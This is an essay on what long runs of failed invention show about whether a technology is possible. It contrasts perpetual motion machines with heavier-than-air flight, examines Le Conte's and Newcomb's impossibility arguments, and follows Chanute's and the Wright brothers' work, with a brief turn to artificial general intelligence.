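# What repeated failure says about whether a technology is possible, from flying machines to artificial general intelligence

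## The question, and two long runs of failure

Inventors have sometimes tried for centuries to build a machine without success. Such a record can mean that the machine is physically impossible, or that its builders still lack the necessary knowledge or a good enough engine or material. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to fund the next attempt or prepare for its success. On 23 December 1848, a writer for the magazine Scientific American put two such records side by side in an article reprinted by the bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books (2021). The article begins by calling flying machines and perpetual motions "very old and unfortunate acquaintances". The Wright brothers flew fifty-five years later, but nobody has built a perpetual motion machine, and physics now rules one out.

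A reader in 1848 would have found little in the two records to show which technology was possible. Both went back centuries and included attempts by able people as well as cranks, and people kept producing new designs despite the failures. Flight's record was, if anything, worse, because its inventors kept dying in their attempts.

### Perpetual motion

A perpetual motion machine would keep doing work, such as raising water or grinding corn, without drawing on fuel, wind, falling water, a wound spring or any other source of energy. The German physicist Max Planck noted in his 1887 prize essay *Das Princip der Erhaltung der Energie* (published in English in 2024) that the name is misleading, because it refers to unending work, not unending movement. A planet that circled the sun forever would therefore not be a perpetual motion machine.

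The classic design was the overbalanced wheel. Jenkins (2013), in *The mechanical career of Councillor Orffyreus, confidence man*, traces it to the Indian astronomer Bhāskara II in the twelfth century; an Arabic treatise brought the idea to Europe. Weights hang from the rim and shift as the wheel turns, so that those on the descending side always sit further from the axle than those on the rising side. The wheel was meant to turn for ever because weights further out have more leverage, but the rising side holds more weights at any moment, so the two sides balance. The Marquess of Worcester, who conceived such a wheel around 1640, claimed to have shown one to Charles I but, Jenkins observes, never quite alleged that it had worked.

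Other inventors tried water. Robert Fludd drew a mill in which falling water turned a wheel, which drove a screw that lifted the water back up. BBVA OpenMind's *The Perpetual Motion Machine* also lists Robert Boyle's "self-filling flask", whose thin spout curls back over the flask's mouth so that liquid creeping up the spout would drip back in. By the nineteenth century, designers were no longer relying on mechanics alone. One scheme used an electrical machine to split water into gases, burned the gases to raise steam, and used the steam to drive the electrical machine.

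Despite the repeated failures, even the best-informed people long disagreed about whether perpetual motion was possible. In the 1710s Johann Bessler, who called himself Orffyreus, exhibited large wheels with their insides covered. The ruler of Hesse-Kassel sealed one in a room for several weeks and found it turning rapidly when he broke the seals. Leibniz recommended the invention to the Tsar's physician, and Willem 's Gravesande, a professor at Leiden, wrote to Newton in its support. Bessler's maid later revealed that members of the household had been turning the wheels from the next room.

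Johann Bernoulli, a good mathematician, fell for the fraud even though he accepted that gravity alone could not keep a wheel going. He supposed that Orffyreus had combined gravity with some other "active principle", since wind, water and living creatures plainly kept going. He thought they were an existence proof, something in nature that already does what the machine is meant to do. He was mistaken, because the sun drives the wind and the rivers, and food drives the animals. But the long list of failed wheels did not contradict him, because those designs had relied on little besides gravity.

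In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences voted to stop examining papers on squaring the circle, the ancient problem of constructing, with ruler and compass, a square equal in area to a given circle. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l’Académie*, quotes the minutes for 3 May, when the members considered a paper on the problem from a valet of the duke of Orléans. The ban also covered trisecting the angle and perpetual motion. BBVA OpenMind attributes the refusal of perpetual motion to the failures, which is reasonable, but the minutes give the narrower reason that examining such papers took considerable time and bore no fruit. That reason concerns the use of members' time and doesn't commit them to the view that a perpetual motion machine is impossible.

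On squaring the circle, at least, the Academy had been careful about this difference. Jacob cites a remark in its memoirs for 1701 that geometers would long ago have unanimously declared the problem insoluble if they accepted the strongest likelihood in place of proof. The proof came in 1882, when Ferdinand Lindemann showed that π is transcendental, meaning that it is not a root of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Every length that ruler and compass can construct from a unit length is a root of such an equation.

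There was already an argument against perpetual motion, though a weak one. *Perpetual Movement*, an article in the first edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, completed in 1771, mentions the attempts "without success" and adds a reason from mechanics: when bodies act on one another, any motion gained in one direction comes with an equal gain in the opposite direction. This principle, the conservation of momentum, is sound, but it does not rule out a perpetual motion machine. Two bodies at rest that sprang apart on their own would conserve momentum while producing work out of nothing.

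### From failed wheels to a law of nature

The argument that rules out a perpetual motion machine took about two and a half centuries to assemble, and failed attempts to build one were part of it from the start. Around 1600 the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin imagined a closed chain draped over a triangular block with two unequal slopes. If the longer stretch of chain outweighed the shorter, the chain would begin to slide. But its arrangement would stay the same as it slid, so it would keep sliding forever and could do work endlessly. Stevin took this to be absurd, concluded that the chain must hang still, and so obtained the correct law for weights on a slope. Galileo and Huygens reasoned in much the same way. Huygens gave no proof that perpetual motion was impossible, and Planck thought he must already have been convinced of it by instinct.

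The same premise helped to show what it is that a machine cannot create. Followers of Descartes held that nature conserves mass times speed, mv. Leibniz held that it conserves mass times the square of speed, mv². A body that falls from a height h reaches the speed

v = √(2gh),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so a fall of four feet gives only twice the speed of a fall of one foot. As Jenkins recounts, 's Gravesande saw what would follow if mv were the right measure. Let a weight come down four feet in four separate drops of one foot, handing over its motion each time. It delivers four units, and two units are enough to throw it back to the top, which leaves two for useful work. He thought for a while that this made perpetual motion possible. Then he measured the dents that falling weights left in wax and soft clay. The dents grew in proportion to the height of the fall, and so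 to v², and on that measure the four drops deliver exactly what the return trip costs. In 1722 he withdrew the argument, though he went on defending Orffyreus.

John Desaguliers, who ran experiments for the Royal Society, concluded that gravity can speed up any wheel only to the extent that the wheel's centre of mass falls. After a full turn every weight is back at its starting height, so the wheel has gained no speed from gravity and has lost some to friction.

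That dealt with gravity but left heat, electricity and chemistry open. In the 1840s Julius Robert Mayer, Ludwig Colding, James Joule and Hermann von Helmholtz, working largely apart, arrived at the general law that energy changes form but its total in an isolated system stays the same. Planck later showed that this law follows if work can be neither created from nothing, as the failed machines were meant to do, nor destroyed. Suppose that a system can pass from state A to state N by two routes, giving out work a on one and a different amount a′ on the other. It then returns to A by any route, giving out work b. The two round trips yield a + b and a′ + b, which cannot both be zero, so at least one of them either creates work from nothing, which is perpetual motion, or destroys it. If neither can happen, then a = a′ and the work depends only on the two states, which means that the system has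 a definite energy.

One kind of perpetual motion machine would conserve energy but is still impossible. An example is a ship that draws heat from the sea and turns all of it into motion. It would violate the second law of thermodynamics, under which no engine working in a cycle can take heat from a source at a single temperature and convert all of it into work. The law grew out of Carnot's question, in *Réflexions sur la puissance motrice du feu* (1824), of whether nature limits the work that heat can yield. He argued that it does, because an engine that beat the limit could run an ideal engine backwards, and the two together would be a perpetual motion machine.

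Planck thought the failures themselves were evidence for these laws, up to a point. People had risked their lives and property on the search for centuries, and he argued that if experience can ever prove a negative indirectly, it does so here. But he also noted that the inventors had worked with only a small part of the forces that physicists knew by 1887, and that the reverse proposition, that work cannot vanish, had no comparable support. Hardly anyone had ever tried to destroy work, just as hardly anyone had tried to turn gold into lead, so the fact that nobody had succeeded counts for little.

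This seems right, and it gives the failures a modest role. They gave Stevin and Huygens good reason to adopt the impossibility of perpetual motion as a premise. The premise became a law because its consequences kept proving true for pendulums, the heat of friction and electric currents, which no builder of wheels had examined. If it had reflected only what Planck called "man's lack of skill", there would have been no reason for it to agree with Joule's temperature measurements.

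### Three explanations of one record

Planck contrasted natural law with lack of skill, but a skilled builder may still be short of materials, so a run of failures has three main explanations. The thing may be infeasible, meaning that no means can achieve it because a law of nature or a proven limit forbids it. There may be missing knowledge, so that the thing can be built but nobody yet understands something the builder needs to know. Or there may be a missing input, a physical resource such as engine power that is not yet good enough or cheap enough. More than one thing can be missing at once. People often say "infeasible" when they have shown only that the thing is infeasible by the means tried.

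Scientific American printed all three readings of flight within twenty-one years. Its 1848 article passed on a proposal from a newspaper in Pontiac, Michigan, whose author admitted that after the failure of wings and balloons "men have begun to think that the end is unattainable". He replied that every bird and insect is heavier than air. He thought flight would become a matter of calculation once experiments showed how much a propeller of a given size and speed could lift. He also described a forty-foot iron car driven by steam. The magazine's writer wished him well and hoped he would remember Newton's apple, as JF Ptak Science Books shows.

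Scientific American's *Aerial Navigation by Steam without Balloons* (1853) was harsher. A Mr Poesche had proposed driving a long boat through the air with a screw. The reviewer answered that the screw had already failed to drive balloons, and that its succeeding without one was "an impossibility", though he invited Poesche to refute him by flying. The evidence supports at most "infeasible by the means tried". In March 1869, Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* instead gave the difficulty as the lack of a material both light and strong. That November, Scientific American's *Aerial Navigation* gave the weight of the boiler as the "grand obstacle" to steam-driven wings.

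None of these writers could have won the argument just by citing the failed attempts. Everyone would have failed if a law of nature made flight impossible, if nobody understood how to balance a machine in the air, or if every engine was too heavy, so the failures alone couldn't show which explanation was right. So many failures do count against a fourth explanation, that flight had been within reach all along and the inventors were unlucky.

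The record also bears on two questions that people tend to confuse: whether a technology can ever be built, and when. Someone in 1848 could have cited the same crashes to predict, correctly, that no one would fly within ten years or, wrongly, that no one ever would. The article of March 1869 separates the two questions by calling flight "theoretically practicable, but practically impracticable". If a technology is infeasible, that settles both questions. If it lacks an input, the date may depend on people with no interest in the project, such as engine makers with other customers, and if engines are improving quickly, a century of failure is a poor guide to the next decade.

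### What a prior does

How much a record of failure should change someone's beliefs depends on their prior, which is the probability they gave each hypothesis before counting that evidence. Evidence shifts belief towards the hypotheses that made it more likely. If two hypotheses predicted the evidence equally well, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. Someone who thinks a missing engine is four times as likely as a physical law against flight to explain the failures should still think so after another hundred crashes, if both explanations made those crashes certain. The crashes lower the probability that flight is already within reach, and raise the probabilities of the other explanations in proportion to what they were before.

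This is why two equally long records of failure can justify different conclusions. A reader in 1848 who had watched birds had reason to assign a low prior probability to flight being infeasible, and could conclude from the failures that it had not been achieved yet. A reader who had followed Desaguliers's argument about wheels was already nearly certain that perpetual motion was impossible, and the failures gave no reason to change that view. The main task is to get the prior right, and Bernoulli's example of living creatures shows that evidence from nature needs checking too.

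People ask the same question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Researchers began pursuing it in the 1950s and several times promised more than they could deliver. Observers have taken these disappointments as a sign that no machine can achieve AGI, that some idea is missing, or that the computers were too weak.

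Someone judging such a record can first check whether the arguments that the technology is impossible cover every possible means or only those tried so far. The next step is to find out why each attempt failed and whether it could have succeeded at the time. These answers are needed before it is worth calculating how much the failures should count and comparing the result with what became of other long runs of failure.

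## Checking an argument that something cannot be done: the case against flight

In November 1888 the geologist Joseph Le Conte published *The Problem of a Flying-Machine* in Popular Science Monthly to argue that nobody would ever build one. He made an impossibility argument, which reasons from general principles, rather than relying on the crashes. Desaguliers had made the same kind of argument against the gravity wheel, and physicists still accept his. Le Conte was reconsidering his own within six years, and we can identify the step at which it fails.

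### Le Conte's fifty-pound limit

Le Conte began with geometry. If an animal or a machine grows without changing shape, its weight grows as the cube of its length, but the strength of its bones or struts grows only as the square, because it depends on the area of their cross-section. This square-cube law means that flying gets harder with size, until at some weight it becomes impossible.

He then looked to nature to find that weight. The heaviest flying animals weigh about fifty pounds, and he took this to be as far as natural selection could go. He thought no machine that people could hope to build would do as well as a bird of the same weight, so the limit for machines could not be above fifty pounds either. But he estimated that a machine with its fuel and pilot would weigh at least three or four hundred pounds, so if all of this is true, no machine can carry a person in flight.

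The square-cube law is true but proves little on its own, as a worked example shows. If a fifty-pound bird with 20 square feet of wing were doubled in every dimension, it would weigh 8 × 50 = 400 pounds, which is Le Conte's figure for the machine, but would have only 4 × 20 = 80 square feet of wing. Each square foot would carry 5 pounds instead of 2.5. The bones would have four times the cross-section and eight times the load, so the stress in them would also double.

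A wing can carry more if it moves faster. When it meets the air at a fixed angle, its lift is proportional to Sv², where S is the wing's area and v its speed. To hold up a weight W, it therefore needs a speed proportional to

√(W/S).

The enlarged bird has twice the weight per square foot, so it must fly √2 times as fast, or 41 per cent faster. Power equals air resistance times speed, and at a fixed angle the resistance is a fixed fraction of the weight. The power needed per pound therefore also rises by 41 per cent.

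So the gap between the heaviest bird and the lightest machine was a single doubling in length. Doubling the bird's length without changing its shape would take a frame that could stand twice the stress and a motor that gave 41 per cent more power for each pound of total weight. That may be difficult, but no law of nature forbids it. The square-cube law doesn't set a maximum weight by itself. For a bird, the maximum also depends on the strength of bone and the power of muscle, so a builder who uses other materials and another motor will have a different maximum.

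The argument therefore depends on the premise that no machine will match an animal, which is false. (The fifty-pound limit was also doubtful, because a bird has to feed itself and breed, so the heaviest one alive need not be the heaviest that could fly.) There was already some evidence against the premise in Scientific American's article of March 1869, which described a steam engine that weighed 13 pounds with its boiler. Steam at 80 pounds per square inch pushed a piston of 3 square inches at 150 feet per minute, which makes 36,000 foot-pounds a minute, or a little over one horsepower. With its car and propeller, the engine weighed 16 pounds, less than many wild geese.

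The comparison with a goose was unfair. The weighing left out water and fuel, the power figure came from a calculation, not a test of the propeller, and the writer assumed that a goose's power "must be vast". But the comparison showed that one could compare engines with animals by measuring both, whereas Le Conte had treated the answer as known.

The machine that the Wright brothers flew in December 1903 was about fifteen times heavier than his limit. A letter from the French experimenter Ferdinand Ferber, quoted alongside *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, gives its weight as 338.61 kilograms (nearly 750 pounds), its wing area as 47.3 square metres (509 square feet) and its motor as 12 horsepower. Each horsepower carried about 62 pounds. Each square foot of wing carried only about 1.5 pounds, less than in the imaginary bird, because the Wrights had given their machine far more wing for its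 weight instead of enlarging a bird.

Le Conte reconsidered the question in *New Lights on the Problem of Flying* (1894), also in Popular Science Monthly, nine years before the Wrights flew. He did so because of results from Samuel Langley, an astronomer who headed the Smithsonian Institution. Langley whirled flat plates through the air on a long arm and measured the forces on them. He found that a faster plate could lie flatter and still hold itself up, so that, friction aside, it needed less power. He calculated that one horsepower could support over 200 pounds at about 45 miles an hour. The Wrights' 62 pounds suggests that this was too hopeful, but it was based on measurements, whereas Le Conte had only had an assumption. The record of failure had grown longer since 1888, so someone who judged by that record alone would have become more pessimistic over those six years.

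### Newcomb's known substances

Simon Newcomb, one of the most eminent American astronomers of his time, knew about this work but was not persuaded. He is now famous for a sentence in which he claimed that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" could be used to fly long distances. He considered this demonstrated as completely as any physical fact could be.

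The sentence comes from Newcomb (1906), *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, published more than two years after the Wrights flew. According to its preface, he took the chapter mainly from an article in The Independent and partly from one in McClure's Magazine. He was more careful in the Independent article of 22 October 1903, which is quoted in Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes*. There he asked whether flight, like squaring the circle, might be a problem that people can never solve, but denied that this was "a necessary conclusion from any past experience". The book leaves that denial out. Today in Science History also says that nobody has found a source for a blunter remark often credited to him, that flight is "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible".

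His main argument was again the square-cube law, and a newspaper summary, *The Prospects for Flying*, confirms that it was already in the 1903 article. He imagined an inventor who makes a flying machine that fits in a watch-case and can carry a button. If the machine weighs 1 gram and the button 2, the wings lift 3 grams. A machine twice as large in every dimension weighs 8 grams and its wings lift 12, so it can carry two buttons. If its dimensions are doubled again, the machine weighs 64 grams but its wings lift only 48, so it cannot leave the table.

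These calculations assume a fixed speed, but Newcomb had explained a few pages earlier that a tilted plane can bear any required weight if it moves fast enough. If the speed can change, the law only increases the power the engine must supply. His answer was that an engine doubled in size would give less than eight times the power. But that claim is about enlarging one steam engine, and an inventor can use a different engine.

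Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor of the telephone, raised a similar objection about wings, that a builder could avoid Newcomb's law by changing the design, in effect joining many small machines together. Newcomb agreed that this was "quite true" and said that his law applied only to two machines built on the same model. He calculated that ten thousand of the button-carriers might lift a man, and then asked how anyone would combine their forces. That is a reasonable question for an engineer to work on, but asking it doesn't prove that it has no answer. After granting Bell's point, Newcomb had no ground for saying that no possible combination would work.

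Newcomb also assumed a particular design in *Is the Airship Coming?* (*McClure's*, 1901). He asked for a metal so light and rigid that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. The Wrights needed less than an eighth of that sheet's 400 square metres, and they used cloth on a braced wooden frame, which gets its stiffness from the bracing rather than the cloth.

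Newcomb saw a similar difficulty with landing. He pictured a plane ten feet square that would have to travel at up to a few hundred feet a second to carry a man, and asked how its owner would stop. But a larger wing can fly more slowly. On its longest flight, by Ferber's figures, the Wrights' machine covered 266 metres in 59 seconds against a wind of 10 metres a second. It was therefore flying through the air at about 14.5 metres, or 48 feet, a second, and the headwind reduced its speed over the ground to less than a third of that. A winged machine can also glide when its engine stops, trading height for speed, rather than fall "a dead mass" as Newcomb supposed. People had been doing this in gliders for years.

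Newcomb claimed only that flight was infeasible by known means. He thought the twentieth century might yet bring flight between continents if someone discovered a way of reversing gravity, or a material a hundred times as strong as steel together with a new force to exploit it. Even his limited claim was wrong, because the Wrights flew using wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine.

People also told Newcomb that the nineteenth century had seen so many wonders that nothing was impossible. He replied that this was a poor inference about "a wonder long sought and never found". The great inventions of his century, such as the railway and the telephone, were not things that people had tried and failed to build for ages. An observer in 1800 would have predicted the flying machine but none of these inventions. This is a good reason not to treat the telephone as evidence for flight, but it doesn't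 support the claim that Newcomb had proved flight impossible.

The false proof did some harm. According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, one reason Americans dismissed the first reports of the Wrights' flights was that scientists such as Newcomb had already explained why nobody could fly. A reader who trusted the proof had a prior close to zero, which made it more sensible to doubt the reports than to believe them. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's sentence against him after a pilot had flown between those two cities.

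### What a bird proves

Birds are a better existence proof of flight than Bernoulli's living creatures were of perpetual motion, since birds really do hold up a body heavier than air by their own power. Newcomb still argued that "The example of the bird does not prove that man can fly". He reasoned that a machine must carry a man to control it, while a bird's brain is part of its body. The man adds some 150 pounds and alone is heavier than any bird that flies. Newcomb also argued that no engine could imitate a bird's muscles, which respond instantly to its nerves.

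His logic is right. A flying bird proves that no law of nature forbids heavier-than-air flight at the bird's weight and with the bird's materials, but not that anyone can build a machine that flies at 750 pounds, or with steel and cloth, or within a given number of years.

Birds refute any argument that would also rule out their own flight. Newcomb's claim that a flier must fall once it slows down is nearly such an argument. He saw that birds land safely, and his only answer was that no mechanical wing could be as flexible as theirs, which replaced a general principle with a guess about engineering.

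Because birds fly, the question also reduces to the differences between a bird and the proposed machine, which people can measure. One difference is the weight of the pilot. Hiram Maxim, who had built a steam-driven machine of several thousand pounds, pointed out that one man's weight matters less in a larger machine. A man of 150 pounds is half the weight of a 300-pound machine but only a fifth of a 750-pound one. Maxim added that engines of a few hundred horsepower can weigh less per horsepower than engines of one or two, though he agreed that a large structure is weaker for its size. The pilot's weight therefore favours a big machine, while the square-cube law favours a small one. Newcomb counted both against flight and predicted that the first successful flier would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker", but he did not work out whether some size in between would satisfy both.

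Birds also inspired a notorious forecast about flight. On 7 October 1903, Langley's full-sized, piloted machine fell into the Potomac River straight after its launch. Two days later, The New York Times ran an editorial called *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. Its writer supposed that evolution might take a thousand years to produce a flying bird from one with rudimentary wings, and ten thousand from one with almost none. On that basis, mathematicians and mechanics might produce a flying machine in "from one million to ten million years". That same day, Orville Wright wrote in his diary that he and his brother had begun to assemble their machine, which flew sixty-nine days later.

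The writer was joking at Langley's expense, so it would be unfair to judge the figure as a serious estimate, but serious estimates can share its bad reasoning. The two numbers for birds were guesses, and the writer multiplied both by a thousand without giving a reason. The existence of birds is no evidence of how fast engineers work, and one failed launch was weak evidence of when people would fly. *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, a defence from the time, regretted the newspaper comment more than the failure itself, since no scientist succeeds in every experiment.

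### Four checks on an impossibility argument

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke later sorted mistakes of this kind into two classes in *Hazards of Prophecy* (Clarke, 1962). A "failure of nerve" occurs when someone has the relevant facts but will not accept what follows from them. A "failure of imagination" occurs when the vital facts are still undiscovered and the forecaster does not allow that they might exist. Clarke put Newcomb in the first class, because the means of flight were already available and because a man who could imagine neutralising gravity did not lack imagination.

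This diagnosis seems too psychological. Clarke also says that Newcomb did not understand aerodynamics, which is a lack of knowledge rather than courage, and in the text Newcomb mistakenly applies a law about one model to every possible machine. Looking for mistakes like that is more useful, since a reader can check an argument without knowing whether its author was brave.

One check is whether the argument rests on a law of nature or on present means. Many arguments combine the two, which can make the rest seem as certain as the law. In 1926 a Professor Bickerton calculated that a gram moving fast enough to escape the earth has 15,180 calories of energy, whereas a gram of nitroglycerine, which he called the most violent explosive, releases fewer than 1,500. He concluded that a shot to the moon was "basically impossible". The conservation of energy is a law, but as Clarke explains, it doesn't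 require each gram of fuel to lift itself out of the earth's gravity. A rocket can burn many pounds of fuel near the ground to send up one pound of cargo. Kerosene with liquid oxygen also holds much more energy than nitroglycerine for the same weight.

An argument that something cannot be done must also cover every design. In 1941 the astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off for each pound it carried to the moon and back. Clarke put the true figure, with the technology of 1962, at very roughly one ton. Campbell's mathematics was correct, but it applied only to one bad plan, with a wasteful route and an acceleration so gentle that the rocket would burn most of its fuel working against gravity at low altitude.

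A third check is to ask what measurement would overturn the argument, and whether anyone has made it. For Le Conte's argument, the relevant measurements were the power an engine produces for its weight and the power a wing needs. Langley measured the second. If nobody has tested the premise that the argument depends on, the argument is no more certain than a guess about that premise, however exact the rest of the calculation is.

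Finally, if nature already contains an example of what the argument says cannot be done, the argument is wrong if it would rule out that example too. Otherwise, it may still be right about the proposed machine, depending on whether the differences between the machine and the natural example matter.

These checks cannot reveal a fact that nobody has discovered. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that people could never learn the chemical composition of the stars, but the spectroscope later made this possible by identifying substances from their light. Ernest Rutherford, a leading expert on the structure of the atom, mocked the idea of harnessing its energy. As Clarke tells it, Rutherford had not considered that a nuclear reaction might release more energy than it took to start, and a chain reaction was running in Chicago five years after his death. Both men may have reasoned well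 from what they knew. An argument based on present means can be sound when it is made and still fail later, so it cannot show that something will never be done.

Clarke drew a bolder lesson in his first law, that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible "is very probably wrong". His examples cannot establish this, because he chose them from the predictions that failed. Distinguished scientists also said that perpetual motion was impossible, and they were right. Desaguliers's argument about the gravity wheel passes the checks that Le Conte's fails. It covers every arrangement of weights and does not depend on the quality of the workmanship. The measurement 's Gravesande made with his falling weights could have overturned the argument, but the result supported it.

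## Working out why the attempts failed: flight from Chanute to the Wrights

Showing that Le Conte and Newcomb were wrong does not explain why everyone who tried to fly had failed. The Chicago engineer Octave Chanute set out to explain it while people were still trying and failing. In *Experiments in Flying* (1900) he recalled that flight had not seemed to him "as visionary as that of perpetual motion", because birds did it every day and the scientists' objections would no longer hold if someone built a light enough motor. The subject took up so much of his time that in 1874 he tied up his notes in red tape and left them tied for fourteen years.

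Chanute's review of the failures became a book, *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894). He had planned six or eight articles for a railway journal but wrote twenty-seven, because he found many more useful experiments than he had expected. He wanted to stop inventors from repeating designs that had already failed. He also wanted to know whether people could reasonably hope to fly with the knowledge and motors of his day, and he concluded that they could.

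### Ten problems instead of one

Chanute found that the machines had failed for so many different reasons that he divided flight into ten problems. An inventor could probably solve each one in several ways, but then had to combine the solutions in one design. The table compares his verdicts with what the Wright brothers did about each problem in their 1903 machine.

| Problem | Chanute's verdict in 1894 | The Wrights' machine in 1903 |
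|---|---|---|
| Resistance and support of the air | Nearly solved for flat surfaces | New measurements, because the old tables were wrong |
| Motor | Nearly solved: steam engines were light enough for a start | Petrol engine of 12 horsepower |
| Means of propulsion | Solved: screws or beating wings would do | Two screws, designed from theory |
| Kind of machine | Nearly solved: fixed wings looked best | Fixed wings, one above the other |
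| Wing area | Nearly solved: it depends on the speed | About 0.7 square feet per pound |
| Materials | Open, but less urgent | Cloth on a wooden frame |
| Balance | Open, and the most important | Movable surfaces that the pilot controls |
| Steering | Open, but probably solvable | The same movable surfaces |
| Taking off under all conditions | Open | Avoided, with a track and a headwind |
| Landing safely anywhere | Open | Avoided, with flat sand |

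Chanute gave these verdicts almost ten years before anyone flew, so they did not rely on hindsight. He was too optimistic about the first problem, as the Wrights discovered, but he was right that balance mattered most and that the last two problems could wait. He expected early machines to need a track or a wind to take off.

Almost every failure in practical trials, he concluded, came from a loss of balance. The air's lift acts as if it were concentrated at one point of the wing, the centre of pressure, and a machine tips unless that point stays in line with its centre of gravity. But the centre of pressure moves whenever the wing's angle to the wind changes. Chanute's introduction to *Progress in Flying Machines* gives a rule for a flat plate of length L at an angle a. The distance of the centre of pressure from the front edge is

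C = (0.2 + 0.3 sin a) L.

On a plate 5 feet from front to back, the center of air pressure is 13 inches behind the front edge at an angle of 3° and 21 inches behind it at 30°. A gust can cause such a shift in an instant. Birds correct for it by instinct, but no inventor had a tested way of making a machine correct for it.

### How light an engine had to be

Chanute also calculated how heavy an engine could be. The air pushes a thin, tilted plate at right angles to its surface, so if the plate holds up a weight W at an angle a, the push backwards is W tan a. Power is that resistance times the speed v. One horsepower is 550 foot-pounds a second, so it can hold up

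W = 550 / (v tan a) pounds.

At 2° and 45 miles an hour (66 feet a second), this comes to about 240 pounds. Langley had measured 209 pounds at that angle with a bare plate.

A real machine must also push its frame and pilot through the air. Chanute listed five results from complete fixed-wing models, which had carried 72 to 110 pounds per horsepower. He settled on 100, which was optimistic, since four of the five were below 90. He guessed that the frame and pilot would make up half the total weight, which left 50 pounds per horsepower for the engine, fuel and supplies. The same method gave 25 pounds for a machine with flapping wings, which needs a heavier frame, and 15 for one that lifts itself with screws. This difference was his main reason for preferring fixed wings.

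In 1890 the lightest steam engines weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, gas engines 88 and electric motors 130, so all were too heavy even by this generous estimate. Within four years Hiram Maxim had built a steam engine of 8 pounds per horsepower, including its condenser, and the inventor Lawrence Hargrave had built one of 10.7. Chanute allowed for the extra power needed to climb and thought that engines of 10 or 15 pounds might succeed if inventors solved the other problems. By his figures, inventors had light enough engines by 1894, and what they still lacked was mostly knowledge.

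### What the Wrights had to learn

Orville and Wilbur Wright studied Chanute's book after the German engineer Otto Lilienthal died in a glider crash in 1896. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, they divide the experimenters of the time into two schools. Langley and Maxim worked mainly on powered flight, and Lilienthal and Chanute on gliding. The brothers preferred gliding, partly because they thought it wasteful to put expensive engines on "wings which no one knew how to manage".

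The Wright brothers thought inventors lacked flying practice. Wilbur Wright (1901), in *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, estimated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years, spread over some two thousand glides. That would be too little practice for a cyclist to ride safely in a crowded street. The brothers planned to practise for hours at a time by flying a manned glider like a kite in the steady winds at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. In 1900 they managed only about two minutes of gliding, because the glider lifted much less than they had calculated.

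The Wrights' method of control worked better. Lilienthal had balanced by swinging his body, which cannot work for a large machine, because gusts push harder on larger wings while the pilot's weight stays the same. Chanute wanted the machine to balance itself, and put its wings on pivots with springs. His pilots had to move only an inch or two, compared with 7 to 15 inches in Lilienthal's glider. The Wrights built a machine with no tendency to right itself and gave the pilot control surfaces. A horizontal rudder in front raised or lowered the nose. Wires twisted the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle and produced more lift than the other, which rolled the machine. Larger wings would catch more of a gust, but twisting them would also produce more force, so this method could work at any size.

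Gliding in 1901 revealed two effects that nobody had predicted. On a flat plate, the centre of pressure moves forward as the nose drops, which helps push the nose back up. The Wrights found that on a curved wing at small angles it moves backward, which pushes the nose down further. They also found that the wing with the steeper angle sometimes sank instead of rising, because the extra drag slowed it and it lost more lift than it had gained. A fixed vertical fin at the back made this dangerous. The brothers solved the problem with a movable rudder that worked together with the twisting of the wings. This gave them control of the third axis, the turning of the nose left or right.

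The lack of lift took longer to explain. According to Lilienthal's tables, the 1900 glider's 165 square feet of wing should have carried a man at an angle of 3° in a wind of about 21 miles an hour, but it needed nearly 20° in a wind of 25 miles an hour. The brothers suspected the shallow curve of the wings, leaky cloth or the tables themselves. In 1901 they gave the wings Lilienthal's deeper curve and nearly doubled their area, to 308 square feet, but the lift again fell far short. Chanute, who watched the trials, told them the construction was not at fault, and the brothers concluded that the tables were wrong.

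Experts had disagreed about air pressure for a long time. Chanute lists six formulas for the pressure on a tilted plate, as a fraction of the pressure P′ on the same plate held square to the wind. Two of them are

P = P′ sin² a and P = P′ · 2 sin a / (1 + sin² a).

At 5° the first gives 0.8 per cent of P′ and the second gives 17 per cent. An inventor who trusted the first would calculate that he needed twenty-three times as much wing area as one who trusted the second. People could easily mistake this kind of missing knowledge for proof that flight was impossible.

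Chanute thought the second formula approximately right because Langley's measurements agreed with it. The Wrights decided not to rely on anyone else's figures. In the autumn of 1901 they built a wind tunnel and measured nearly fifty small surfaces at every 2.5 degrees from 0° to 45°, or about nine hundred readings. They found that a square plate received more pressure at 30° than at 45°, a result so odd that they doubted it. Chanute's formula instead gives 80 per cent of P′ at 30° and 94 per cent at 45°.

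They checked this with a weathervane made of two plates set 80° apart, so each met the wind at 40° when the vane pointed straight into it. Suppose a gust turns the vane so that one plate is at 39° and the other at 41°. If pressure rises with the angle, the plate at 41° pushes the vane back into line. If the Wrights' measurements were right, the plate at 39° would get more pressure and push the vane further round, until the plates met the wind at about 30° and 50°. The vane did turn out of line in this way.

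The brothers used their own tables to build the glider of 1902, made nearly a thousand glides in two months and flew in winds of up to 36 miles an hour. They turned to power only after these flights. Orville Wright recalled in Flying (1913), an aviation magazine, that no data on air propellers existed. They had hoped to borrow the theory of ships' propellers, but marine engineers had only rules of thumb. After months of argument the brothers worked out a theory that treated a propeller as a wing moving in a spiral. Their first propellers turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim or Langley had achieved.

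The power an engine must supply in level flight shows how much this knowledge was worth. It is

P = W v d / e,

where d is the air resistance as a fraction of the weight W, and e is the efficiency of the propellers. With 12 horsepower and e = 0.66, the Wrights had about 8 useful horsepower. At their airspeed of 48 feet a second, that gives a thrust of 91 pounds, or about an eighth of the machine's weight. With propellers of 50 per cent efficiency they would have needed 16 horsepower instead of 12. Better wings and propellers therefore did some of the work of a better engine.

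This formula does not include balance, which the Wrights had still not completely solved when they flew in December 1903. In 1904 their machine sometimes tipped over sideways while circling, whatever the pilot did.

### Langley's two launches

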